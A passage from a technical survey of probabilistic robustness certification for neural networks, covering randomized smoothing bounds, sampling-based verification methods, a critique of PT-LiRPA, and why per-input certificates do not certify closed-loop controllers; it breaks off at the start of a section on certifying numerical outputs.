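In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence. They showed that if a noise distribution certifies an ℓp radius of ε for every base classifier, its variance on at least 99% of the pixels must be at least of order ε²·d^(1 − 2/p), where d is the number of pixels. For ℓ∞, the variance must therefore grow in proportion to d. They concluded that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d gives close to the best ℓ∞ radius smoothing can certify.

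Yang and colleagues found that even when the noise can depend on the image, the radius can be at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2) when p is above 2. To rule out noise so strong that it makes the classifier useless, they required that some base classifier can still tell apart any two images at a distance of 1 or more. They call this "a very mild assumption", but in ℓ∞ it applies even to two photographs that differ only in a single pixel, black in one and white in the other, which a classifier of photographs has no need to tell apart.

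These theorems constrain how the noise must grow with d more tightly than how much noise a given image needs. Suppose the leading class has 75% of the votes, its only rival has 25%, and the defender wants to cover changes of up to 8 grey levels on ImageNet. The explicit version of Blum and colleagues' theorem requires an average noise strength of at least 0.61 per pixel value, while Gaussian noise would need 18. The theorem therefore does not rule out noise up to 30 times weaker than the Gaussian. If the noise is independent across pixels, Kumar and colleagues' limit rules out noise more than about two times weaker than the Gaussian.

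It is also unclear how much the extra noise must reduce accuracy. Blum and colleagues argue that in large images the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information. But when the extra pixels come from higher resolution, averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise, as in Cohen and colleagues' argument about σ. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224 by 224 photograph into a 32 by 32 thumbnail and reduces noise with σ = 3.2 to about 0.46. Covering 8 grey levels on ImageNet should therefore be no harder than covering them on thumbnails. Even on thumbnails this is hard, since 0.46 is the minimum noise level and assumes a unanimous vote.

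*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a related result by Wu and colleagues, which limits the certified ℓ2 radius for any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. For Gaussian noise on large images, the limit is about 5σ. A defender therefore can't certify a larger radius without adding more noise to each pixel, even on larger images.

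### Using more information about the base classifier

As Zargarbashi and colleagues point out, the standard bound uses no information about the network except its vote share. The certificate must therefore hold for every base classifier with that vote share, including very strange ones, and the impossibility results rely on this. Measuring another property of the network can rule out some of these classifiers.

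In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure a second vote share under noise from a different distribution. Suppose the leading class wins 80% of the votes under Gaussian noise. The worst possible base classifier is then a half-space that gives another answer on 20% of the noisy copies. In a large image, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have almost the same length, so this half-space would give another answer on nearly 20% of the shorter half of the vectors. If the actual network always gives the leading class on the shorter half, it can't be the half-space. The remaining candidates are less harmful, so the certified radius grows.

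Li, Zhang and colleagues proved that the gain can grow with the size of the image. They assume that the base classifier is right on essentially all noise shorter than some length, and that a fixed share of the Gaussian noise is that short. For large enough d and a suitable smoothing distribution, the certified ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which doesn't depend on d and is about two and a half grey levels when σ = 0.5. This is consistent with the impossibility results, which cover certificates based only on ordinary vote shares.

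No finite sample can confirm that a classifier is correct under essentially all short noise vectors. Tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may meet this condition for a significant portion of images. Their certificates remain valid when the condition fails, because they use measured bounds on both vote shares, but the radius may then stop growing with √d. With 100,000 samples, their method consistently certified larger radii than the standard method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to their review, earlier attempts to use the size of the network's gradient as extra information needed many samples and gained little.

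### Incoming noise as strong as the smoothing noise

The certificate doesn't cover an image that already contains random noise of strength σ. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 13.9, while the radius certified using 100,000 noisy copies is at most about 0.95.

A better proof couldn't close this gap using the same vote share. If the incoming image already contains noise of strength σ, smoothing adds more noise of the same strength, and the base classifier receives noise of strength √2σ. At σ = 0.25, this combined noise has a typical length of 19.6. The noise in the defender's 100,000 copies has a typical length of 13.9 and varies by only about 0.18, so none of it will come near 19.6. A base classifier could therefore classify all of those copies correctly and still be wrong on every input it receives when the incoming image is already noisy.

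The defender can fix this by also measuring the base classifier at noise level √2σ. If it returns a class other than the expected one on a fraction e of those copies, the smoothed classifier can change its answer on at most a fraction 2e of the noisy incoming images, because each change requires at least half the votes to go to other classes. Like PROVEN, this bounds the violation probability and requires the same knowledge of the incoming noise.

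### Noise that changes from one image to another

No single σ is best for every image. An image near a decision boundary needs weak noise to keep the right label, while one far from any boundary could have a larger certified radius with stronger noise. This is a reason to choose σ separately for each image.

When σ depends on the image, an attacker who changes the image can also change σ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows how badly this affects the proof. If σ falls by 5%, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image becomes shorter by about 2.8σ, roughly four times the normal variation in its length. A base classifier could then return A when the noise is long and B when it is short. The worst-case region for B becomes a ball instead of a half-space, and the prediction can change even if the image barely changes.

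Súkeník and colleagues calculated how similar the two noise levels must be before any certificate is possible. For a vote share of 0.999, the lower σ must be at least this fraction of the higher one:

| Dataset | Minimum ratio |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.994 |

At this vote share, a constant σ of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 1.55. If σ varies, even a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 requires σ to be at least 0.477 for every image within that distance, and in practice the values must be even closer to 0.5. Súkeník and colleagues found that earlier methods with varying noise had no valid proof. Their own method has a valid proof, but it allows σ to change only very slowly from image to image.

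Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let σ vary freely as long as it stays constant inside the certified ball. Every image in the ball then goes through the same smoothed classifier, so the ordinary theorem applies there. Outside the ball σ can jump to any value. They use smoothing twice to guarantee this:

1. A smoothed network with fixed noise of its own picks σ from a short list. It also certifies a radius within which it would make the same choice.
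2. A second smoothed network uses that σ to classify the image and certify a radius for the class.
3. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two.

Each step gets half of the permitted sampling error. Halving α only reduces the largest radius for 100,000 copies from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. But an image near the border between two noise levels gets a small radius even if the second network classifies it very confidently.

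Earlier methods kept σ locally constant by storing regions of images at test time, so the result for one image could depend on which images came before it. Dual smoothing doesn't need this storage, but takes about 60% longer to run than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative improvements in certified accuracy over earlier methods with varying noise of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0.

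### Different noise for different pixels

A defender can also vary the noise within an image, for example by adding less at the centre, where the subject usually is. Hong and colleagues proved that rescaling adapts any standard certificate to this kind of noise. If ordinary noise gives a radius of R and the defender multiplies the noise on pixel i by σᵢ, the new certificate covers every perturbation δ for which (δ₁/σ₁, …, δ_d/σ_d) has a norm of at most R.

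With two pixels, R = 1 and multipliers of 1 and 2, the certificate covers an ellipse that extends 1 unit from its center along one axis and 2 along the other. The largest circle inside it has a radius of 1, so the smallest multiplier sets the certified radius. Uneven noise increases that radius only if the base classifier handles it well enough for the vote share to rise.

Hong and colleagues also measure the volume of the certified region by multiplying R by the geometric mean of the multipliers, which gives 1.41 in this example. They describe this as an auxiliary measure rather than a guarantee, since an attacker can choose the direction in which the ellipse is narrowest. They report that certified accuracy improves by up to 182.6% at large radii, but they can train their noise generators to increase either the radius or the volume. Anyone comparing their method with ordinary smoothing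 therefore has to state whether the comparison uses the radius or the volume.

The proof is sound if the pattern of noise is the same for every image. Hong and colleagues also have a version in which a network computes the pattern from each image. Their proof for this version keeps the pattern computed from the clean image while the attacker changes the image. But a deployed system under attack receives only the changed image, so it would compute the pattern from that image and run a different smoothed classifier from the one in the proof. Closing this gap would require showing that the pattern is constant throughout the certified ball, as Sun and colleagues do for σ.

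### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems discard noisy copies that break a physical constraint or that the base classifier is not confident about, then count the votes of the remaining copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) showed that using the resulting vote shares in the standard formula can produce a false certificate.

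Suppose a system discards 90% of its noisy copies of an image, then classifies 90% of the rest as A and 10% as B. Out of all the copies, 9% are classified as A and 1% as B. The proof applies to these shares, which give a radius of 0.49σ. If we used only the remaining copies, with p_A = 0.9, the standard formula would give 1.28σ, but the proof doesn't apply there because the number of copies kept can change as the image changes.

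Khilji and colleagues give an example in which the input is a single number and σ = 1. The system labels noisy values below −1 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. At an input of −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the remaining votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away. Computing the shares from all noisy values, including the discarded ones, gives a radius of exactly 0.1. In a case study of a published confidence filter, they also found actual label changes inside radii computed only from the values that were kept.

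The standard formula remains valid if the set of permitted values is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A fixed range for each pixel is convex. The formula also remains valid if values are clipped back into range, because the base classifier can do the clipping as its first step. For filters in general, the vote shares among the noisy copies that pass the filter give no guarantee, since some filter with the same shares has its boundary arbitrarily close to the image. Including the discarded copies in the total restores a guarantee and takes no extra runs of the network. For some filters, Khilji and colleagues could instead limit how widely the remaining noise spreads. The older Rényi bound then works on the vote shares among the remaining copies, and for one image classifier it certified more images than including the discarded copies did.

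### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that even valid certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. Their main objection is that a certificate applies to whatever image the system receives, so if an attacker has already changed the image, the system may certify the wrong class. They give the example of a useless classifier that certifies every input because it always returns the same class with a vote share of 75%. They add that norm balls usually leave out attacks such as rotation, and that an attacker who can see the certified radius knows where not to search.

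Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate doesn't need to detect an attack, because a change smaller than the certified radius doesn't affect the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers whose changes are known to be that small. Certified accuracy on labelled test images helps to answer the separate question of whether the original prediction was right.

A certificate also constrains attacks larger than its radius. If the original image has a certified radius of R for one class and the attacked image has a certified radius of R′ for another, the balls around them can't overlap, so the attacker must have moved the image by at least R + R′. Seeing the radius may shorten the attacker's search, but a smaller change can't work except in the rare cases where sampling error produced a false certificate.

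This reply holds only if there is a believable limit on what the attacker can do. Someone who can edit the image file has no reason to stop at a third of a grey level per pixel. A larger change can move the image well inside another class's region, where the system will return the wrong answer with a valid certificate.

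## Later methods that assume less about the noise

PROVEN calculates the violation probability from a formula that requires the noise to be independent across pixels. Anyone who can generate the noise can instead estimate this probability by adding noise to the image many times, running the network on each copy and counting how often the prediction changes. Several later methods refine this estimate, and others keep PROVEN's linear bounds but use them differently.

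### Counting failures

Suppose 69,075 noisy copies of an image all keep the original prediction. If the violation probability were 10⁻⁴ or more, the probability of seeing no violations would be at most (1 − 10⁻⁴)^69,075 = 0.001. The violation probability is therefore below 10⁻⁴ with 99.9% confidence. CERTIFY applies the same binomial bound to vote shares.

The bound holds for any network and any noise that can be sampled. The draws must be independent of each other, but the pixels within a draw can be correlated. The samples could even be 69,000 photographs of a still scene, which would remove the need for a model of the noise. A single count of changed predictions covers all rival classes. Running the network on 69,000 samples would take about 76 seconds per image at the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported for smoothing on ImageNet.

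A network passes the test reliably only if its true violation probability is well below the certified bound. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, the network gets through 69,000 draws without a failure only half the time. Allowing one failure raises the required number of draws to about 92,000.

PROVEN takes no samples, so its bound has no sampling error and is the same on every run. It can also certify very small failure probabilities with little computation. Certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by counting takes 6.9 billion draws. With PROVEN, the factor in Hoeffding's formula rises from 4.29 to 6.44, which shrinks the radius by a third if the linear bounds stay the same. PROVEN's guarantee also covers every noise distribution that meets its conditions, while counting with uniform noise guarantees nothing about coin-toss noise of the same size. However, PROVEN depends on its assumptions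 about the noise, access to the network's weights and the tightness of the linear bounds.

### How much radius the linear bounds cost

Anderson and Sojoudi arrived at almost the same test through scenario optimization, a technique from control theory. It takes a condition that must hold with high probability and replaces it with one that must hold on every sample. They draw N noisy images, compute the margin for each and take the smallest. If the smallest margin is not negative, the violation probability is at most v, except with probability α, provided that

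N ≥ (2/v)·( ln(1/α) + 1 ).

The certificate amounts to checking that no sample fails, because the smallest margin is non-negative exactly when none does. The general theorem behind it requires more samples than necessary: about 25,000 for v = 0.001 and α = 10⁻⁵, when 11,500 are enough by the binomial calculation.

They find the largest radius by bisection, drawing fresh samples at each step. Each step adds a chance of a false pass, so the sampling error for the whole search is α times the number of steps, which is only 0.02% for 20 steps.

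They compared the result with PROVEN on MNIST classifiers, using uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball, ten images per network and one randomly chosen rival class per image. These are some of the radii for a violation probability of at most 0.1%:

| Network | Worst-case radius | PROVEN | Sampling | Ratio of sampling to PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×[20], ReLU | 0.02746 | 0.04864 | 0.35044 | 7 |
| 3×[1024], ReLU | 0.02397 | 0.03531 | 0.64541 | 18 |
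| 4×[1024], ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01289 | 0.56906 | 44 |
| 4×[1024], tanh | 0.00682 | 0.00745 | 0.47325 | 64 |

Anderson and Sojoudi summarise this as regions "nearly 50 times larger", which understates their best result. The sampled radii are very large. If the pixels run from −0.5 to 0.5, as in PROVEN's experiments, uniform noise of up to 0.57 in either direction spans more than the distance from black to white.

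A second experiment used four linear classifiers with random weights to find the source of the difference. The linear bounds are exact for linear classifiers, so only Hoeffding's inequality can reduce PROVEN's radii. Sampling gave radii only 1.6 to 1.7 times as large as PROVEN's, about what one would expect because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for noise harsher than uniform. The linear bounds therefore probably account for a factor of more than 25 in the difference on the 4×[1024] ReLU network.

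The extra radius took more computing time at strict targets. On a laptop, the search for the 4×[1024] ReLU network took 535 seconds, compared with 67 for PROVEN. With a permitted violation probability of 25%, it took 1.5 seconds, compared with 55 for PROVEN, because about 100 samples are enough. But the test is much stricter than necessary at that target. When Anderson and Sojoudi checked their certified radii with 48,000 further samples, noise changed the prediction on at most 0.3% of draws. A test that allowed some failures would come closer to the permitted 25%. With 1,000 samples, it could accept about 190 failures at the same sampling error.

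Anderson and Sojoudi's companion paper extends the method from a yes-or-no certificate to a region that contains most of the network's outputs. The user chooses a family of shapes, such as balls or ellipsoids, and an optimizer picks the one that contains every sampled output, stays as far as possible inside the safe region and is not too large. With enough samples, the chosen shape contains a new output with probability at least 1 − v, though this guarantee has a small chance of failing because the samples are random. They optimize for size and safety together because the smallest ball around the outputs may extend into the unsafe region even when every output is safe.

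### Sampling until the answer is clear

A verifier can stop sampling once the answer is clear, rather than fix the number of samples in advance. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) describes PROVERO, a tool that works this way. The user supplies a property, such as "this noisy image is misclassified", a threshold θ, a tolerance t and a sampling error α. PROVERO then samples inputs and returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − α if the property's true probability is at most θ, and "no" with probability at least 1 − α if it is above θ + t. Either answer is acceptable in between, so a "yes" only certifies that the violation probability is at most θ + t.

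The obvious alternative is to estimate the probability to within t/2 and compare it with the threshold. The standard formula requires 12·ln(1/α)/t² samples, or 55 million for t = 0.001 and α = 0.01. Baluta and colleagues calculate that this would take more than 1,083 hours of GPU time for a 152-layer network, even in a version optimized for speed.

Most of that work is unnecessary if the true probability is far from the threshold. When θ is 0.1 and the true probability is 0.01, a few hundred samples can tell them apart. PROVERO saves samples by running tests with varying thresholds and tolerances, and the sampling error has to account for all of these tests. The standard formula is also especially inefficient for rare failures. With t = 10⁻⁴ and α = 0.001, it requires 8.3 billion samples, while 69,000 samples without a failure support a similar conclusion.

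PROVERO needs only the network's outputs and independent samples. The network may itself be random, like PixelDP, as long as one run does not affect the next. Baluta and colleagues also use PROVERO to measure "adversarial hardness", the largest radius at which the share of misclassified inputs stays below a low threshold. They report that this radius correlates strongly with the perturbation sizes that attacks find, although it measures something different. For smoothing, the share of misclassified inputs can matter more than the distance to the nearest one. In their example of two base classifiers, the one whose nearest error is further away misclassifies most of the ball, so smoothing it gives the wrong class, while smoothing the other gives the right one.

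### Estimating very rare failures

Counting becomes impractical when failures are extremely rare. To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% takes around 100 billion draws. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, break such a probability into a product of larger ones with a method called adaptive multi-level splitting:

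1. Draw N noisy images and compute the smallest margin over the rival classes for each.
2. Keep a fixed share of the images, say the tenth with the lowest margins, and note the highest margin among them. This is the new level.
3. Copy the kept images at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps that follow the noise distribution but never go above the level.
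5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where the prediction changes, and multiply the shares together.

If a tenth of the images survive each round, nine rounds correspond to a probability of 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 images and 100 random steps per image in each round, that takes roughly 9 million runs of the network. The method works for any architecture and also produces a collection of misclassified images. It requires a way to draw samples, the noise density (at least up to a constant), and a numerical margin rather than just the predicted class.

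The estimate has no formal guarantee. The random steps may not explore the noise thoroughly, and the levels help only if the margin falls gradually towards the failures. If a network has a small pocket of errors surrounded by images with large margins, the method can move all its samples towards another part of the boundary and miss the pocket.

When no failures exist, the level would never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. Because the running estimate only decreases, the final estimate would also have been below that minimum, but the true probability may not be. They acknowledge this, describing the conclusion as a statistical estimate when the method finds no violation. If the method does find one, that proves a violation exists.

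### Dividing up the input distribution

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) drops the independence assumption without introducing sampling error. Its algorithm divides the input space into boxes and uses a worst-case method such as CROWN to bound the margin on each box. If the lower bound is non-negative, every input in the box is safe. If the upper bound is negative, every input is a violation. The algorithm splits the undecided boxes into smaller ones, starting with the most probable. At any moment, the violation probability lies between the total probability of the violating boxes and that total plus the probability of the undecided boxes.

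For the two-input network from the PROVEN derivation, with uniform noise in a ball of radius 2.5, the true violation probability is 2%. Fast-Lin's bounds and Hoeffding's formula give an upper limit of 93%. Cutting the ball into four equal squares and bounding each by simple interval arithmetic proves three of them safe, which lowers the limit to 25%. Cutting the fourth square into four smaller ones lowers it to 12.5%. Boetius and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the limits converge to the true probability.

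The method needs a distribution for which the probability of a box can be calculated. Many distributions with dependent inputs meet this requirement, including mixtures and Bayesian networks. The method can also handle correlated Gaussian noise by adding a linear layer in front of the network that makes independent noise correlated.

The number of inputs limits the algorithm, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image just once gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Boetius and colleagues tested it on benchmarks with one to eight inputs, including the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. On one robustness problem for those networks, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average on a desktop computer without a graphics card, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier verifier on more powerful hardware. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Boetius and colleagues leave rounding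 errors in the computed probabilities for later work.

PROVEN and this algorithm therefore suit opposite cases, since Hoeffding's formula improves on the worst-case bound only when there are many inputs.

### Sampled ranges for hidden neurons

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* introduces PT-LiRPA, which uses samples to tighten the linear bounds. It draws random images uniformly from the ball, runs them through the network and records the smallest and largest input to each neuron, whereas Fast-Lin and CROWN prove a range for each input. It then builds the linear bounds from the sampled ranges in the usual way and checks whether the lower bound stays positive throughout the ball.

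Sampled ranges can never be wider than the true ones, so the lines may be wrong for images that put a neuron's value outside its sampled range. The paper's first guarantee uses a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks to limit the share of such images. If n samples set a limit, then with probability 1 − Rⁿ at least a fraction R of future samples will fall within it, whatever their distribution.

This formula applies to a one-sided limit, but a neuron's range has two ends. For R = 99.9% and 99% confidence, the formula gives 4,603 samples, which give a two-sided range only 94% confidence. Reaching 99% would take about 6,600 samples.

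Covering every neuron at once takes more samples, because the permitted exceptions must be divided among them. For a network with 2,048 hidden neurons, the paper's condition requires 25 million samples per neuron to cover 99.9% of the ball with 99% confidence. The experiments use 350,000, enough to cover about 93%.

This first guarantee relies on the uniform distribution, although the paper claims that PT-LiRPA, unlike PROVEN and smoothing, "does not rely on specific input distributions". The samples are uniform, so the covered fraction is a fraction of the ball's volume. For a neuron that adds up all 784 pixels, each of which can move by up to ε, the largest change in the sum among 350,000 uniform samples is typically about 75ε. Uniform noise will almost never exceed that, but coin-toss noise exceeds it in one direction or the other on about 0.7% of draws. Another distribution could put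 all its probability on the images that the guarantee leaves out.

### The extreme-value correction

The second guarantee is meant to cover every image in the ball. It widens each sampled range by an amount taken from extreme value theory, which studies how the largest and smallest values in a sample behave. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two smallest sampled inputs to a neuron. The lower end of the range moves down from Y₁ by

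(Y₂ − Y₁) / ( (1 − p)^(−a) − 1 ),

where p is the permitted chance of an error and a describes how quickly the samples thin out towards the minimum. The paper estimates a from the spacing of the sampled values. The upper end moves up in the same way. With m neurons there are 2m ends, so all the ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. If this holds, the linear bounds are valid for every image in the ball, and no knowledge of the real noise distribution is needed beyond its limit.

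In the paper's worked example, a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, the exact output ranges from −33.0 to 18.89. CROWN's bounds are −42 and 24.3. PT-LiRPA raises the lower bound to −34.9 and leaves the upper bound unchanged. But applying the corrected sampling directly to the output gives a range from −34.02 to 18.83, which misses the true maximum. The paper presents this as a reason to combine sampling with linear bounds, which add some slack. However, the linear bounds are guaranteed only if the hidden neurons' ranges are correct, and those ranges come from the same corrected sampling.

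The neuron that adds up 784 pixels is a harder test. Its true range is ±784ε, but with 350,000 samples and p = 0.01, the formula typically extends the sampled range of ±75ε to less than ±200ε. The theory applies to samples that come close to the extreme, and uniform samples in 784 dimensions almost never do, since the probability that the sum reaches even half its maximum is below 1 in 10¹³⁹.

A smaller p makes the range far too wide. An overall confidence of 99% with 2,048 neurons requires p to be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. If a is 3, roughly the paper's estimate for this neuron, each end of the range moves by 137,000 times the gap between the two most extreme samples, which makes the range hundreds of times wider than the true range. The paper measures the correction's size at p = 0.01, which it describes as ensuring 99% confidence "in the final results", but at that p the expression 1 − 2mp is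 negative for any network with more than 50 neurons.

The exponent also appears to be inverted. If the probability of a value within y of the minimum is proportional to yᵃ, a direct calculation gives an exponent of 1/a instead of a. With a = 3 and p = 0.01, the printed formula would then cover the true minimum 91% of the time instead of 99%.

Some evidence suggests that the resulting bounds can still be correct. For one image and a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the paper compares PT-LiRPA's bounds with the exact ranges of all ten outputs, and the bounds contain every range. A wrong range for a neuron doesn't make the output bounds wrong if its ReLU stays active or stays inactive throughout the ball, which is common when the ball is small. But ten outputs for one image are too few to establish a 99% guarantee, particularly at the larger radii PT-LiRPA is meant to certify.

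### The comparison with PROVEN and smoothing

The paper compares average certified ℓ∞ radii on ten images per network. These are six of its seven results:

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024], ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST 3×[1024], ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST 3×[1024], tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0136 | 0.0129 | 0.0257 |
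| MNIST 4×[1024], sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10 5×[2048], ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024], ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA has the largest radius in every row except the last, where smoothing has a larger one. The headline gains of 3.31 times over PROVEN and 2.26 times over smoothing come from the CIFAR-10 5×[2048] and MNIST sigmoid networks.

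The PROVEN figures come from Weng and colleagues' paper, because their code was not available, so they were measured on a different set of images. On the MNIST 3×[1024] ReLU network, CROWN's average radius was 0.0240 on PROVEN's images but is 0.0311 on the new ones. PROVEN improved on CROWN's radius by 47%. The same percentage gain on the new images would give 0.046, and PT-LiRPA's advantage would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5. On the 2×[1024] ReLU network, the same adjustment would put PROVEN ahead, with a radius of about 0.063 compared with PT-LiRPA's 0.056. The adjustment is rough, since the gain varies from image to image, but a sample of ten images can produce differences of this size.

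The smoothing column describes the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and smoothing's natural guarantee is in ℓ2. By the usual conversion, the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.0078 would correspond to an ℓ2 radius of 0.43, but the paper gives neither the noise level nor the conversion it used. Its networks came from the CROWN experiments, which did not include the training on noisy images that smoothing needs.

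The confidence levels don't match either. The paper lists all three probabilistic methods at 99% or more, but PROVEN's published radii are for 99.99%, which refers to the violation probability, not estimation error.

The paper also states that the guarantees of PROVEN and smoothing hold for every input in the ball. This is true of smoothing, apart from its sampling error, but not of PROVEN. PROVEN's linear bounds hold for every input in the ball, but its certificate allows the prediction to change on 0.01% of draws. The certificate is therefore closer to PT-LiRPA's first guarantee, which also permits exceptions, than to the second.

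The most promising results come from adding PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that splits hard problems into smaller regions. On 24 TinyImageNet problems from a verification competition, α,β-CROWN alone left six undecided. Adding PT-LiRPA classified all six as safe and cut the total time from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On 72 CIFAR-10 problems, the combination classified as safe the two that α,β-CROWN alone left undecided, and took about a quarter of the time. On two benchmarks with small networks, where α,β-CROWN already solved every problem, adding PT-LiRPA did not change the answers.

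These answers apply to every image in a region, so they depend on the extreme-value correction. Splitting also lowers the confidence, because each new region needs its own sampled ranges and each set of ranges can be wrong. With B regions the confidence is 1 − 2mpB, not the 1 − 2mp that the paper gives.

A plain count certifies a much larger radius if one drops the claim about every image and keeps only the guarantee for uniform noise. On the MNIST 3×[1024] ReLU network, Anderson and Sojoudi certified a radius of 0.645 for uniform noise at 99.9%, nearly ten times PT-LiRPA's 0.0665.

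## Why a certificate for one classification does not certify a controller

PROVEN and randomized smoothing come from image classification, where a certificate covers one fixed input, the model picks from a finite set of classes, and failure means the predicted class changes. Newer methods, such as the one in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, often start from the same setting. A controller observes its surroundings, acts, and then observes the result, and it may meet none of these conditions.

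### What changes in a closed loop

In a closed loop, the controller's outputs change the state it observes next. Suppose a vehicle is x units from the centre of its lane, and this distance grows by 10% per step without correction. A push toward the centre gives a new distance of 1.1x − 1, and a push away from it gives 1.1x + 1.

At a distance of 1, a wrong push moves the vehicle to 2.1, and two correct pushes then bring it back to 0.44. At a distance of 9, a wrong push moves it to 10.9, and it can never return, because beyond 10 the distance grows by more than a push can correct. Both errors are changed labels, and they count equally toward a violation probability.

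Many controllers output a number, such as a steering angle, instead of a label. Almost any noise changes that number slightly, so the probability that the output changes is close to 100% even when the vehicle drives perfectly. PROVEN's theorem could still apply if one replaces the margin function with, for example, 5 degrees minus the steering angle, and bounds the probability that it falls below zero. But someone must first determine which angles are safe, which depends on the vehicle's speed and position.

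Noise that persists over time can turn harmless errors into a failure. Seven wrong pushes in a row take the vehicle from 1 to 11.4. If each push is wrong with probability 10⁻⁴ and the noise is independent from step to step, the probability of seven wrong pushes in a row is 10⁻²⁸. If the noise comes from a smear on the camera lens, the same smear can cause all seven errors, and the probability can be as high as 10⁻⁴. PROVEN's formula assumes that the noise is independent between the pixels of one image, but this assumption doesn't cover how the noise in one image relates to the noise in the next.

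### How the risk adds up

Suppose PROVEN limits the probability of a violation to 10⁻⁴ at each step. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. Adding the limits over those steps gives an upper limit of 10% on the probability of at least one violation. (If the violations were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10⁻⁴, that probability would be 9.5%.) After 10,000 steps the sum reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

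Keeping the total failure probability at 10⁻⁴ over 1,000 steps requires a limit of 10⁻⁷ per step. This raises the factor in Hoeffding's formula from 4.29 to 5.68, which shrinks the radius by about a quarter if the linear bounds stay the same. Checking the per-step limit by counting failures would take 69 million noisy copies of each state at 99.9% confidence.

The sum is valid only if the limit holds at every state the system may reach, so a high success rate on test images isn't enough. If 99% of states had a certificate and each step landed on a state at random, the chance that all 1,000 steps had one would be about 1 in 23,000.

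Even limiting the probability of a mistake at every state isn't enough when noise persists, because the noise affects which states the system reaches. Suppose a position sensor has a constant but unknown bias, and the vehicle settles wherever the sensor reads zero. At each position, the controller makes a mistake only for a narrow band of biases with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the band at each position contains the bias that leads the vehicle there, every vehicle eventually makes the mistake. The limit at each step therefore has to hold for the noise distribution conditional on everything that has happened so far.

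In randomized smoothing, the sampling errors also add up. With α = 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the expected number of false certificates per run can be as high as one. Lowering α to 10⁻⁶ brings the total back to 0.001 and shrinks the radius only slightly. Time is a bigger obstacle. Cohen and colleagues reported 110 seconds per image for ImageNet, so certification at that speed could not keep up with a system that acts once a second.

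### Controllers with few inputs

Many controllers have only a few inputs, well below the 19 that PROVEN's Hoeffding bound needs at 99.99% to exceed the worst-case radius. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose prototypes *Reluplex* verified, has five inputs, so PROVEN's radius is at most 52% of the worst-case radius. Cartpole, a standard test problem in which a cart has to balance a pole, has four inputs. Some Cartpole controllers receive the last five observations at once, which makes 20 inputs, and the largest possible gain is then about 4%.

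Smoothing works with any number of inputs, but a controller's inputs usually have different units, so the errors that the certificate covers depend on how the inputs are scaled. In a related set of collision-avoidance networks, the relative altitude runs from −8,000 to 8,000 feet, each aircraft's vertical speed from −100 to 100 feet per second, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally from 0 to 40 seconds. Without scaling, an ordinary norm ball would treat errors of one foot, one foot per second and one second as equal. Dividing each input by its range removes the units, but then an error of 160 feet in altitude is treated as equal to an error of 0.4 seconds, because each is 1% of its range.

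### Certifying a range instead of a label

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) extended smoothing to numerical outputs in *Detection as Regression*. To protect object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image, they treated detection as predicting numbers.

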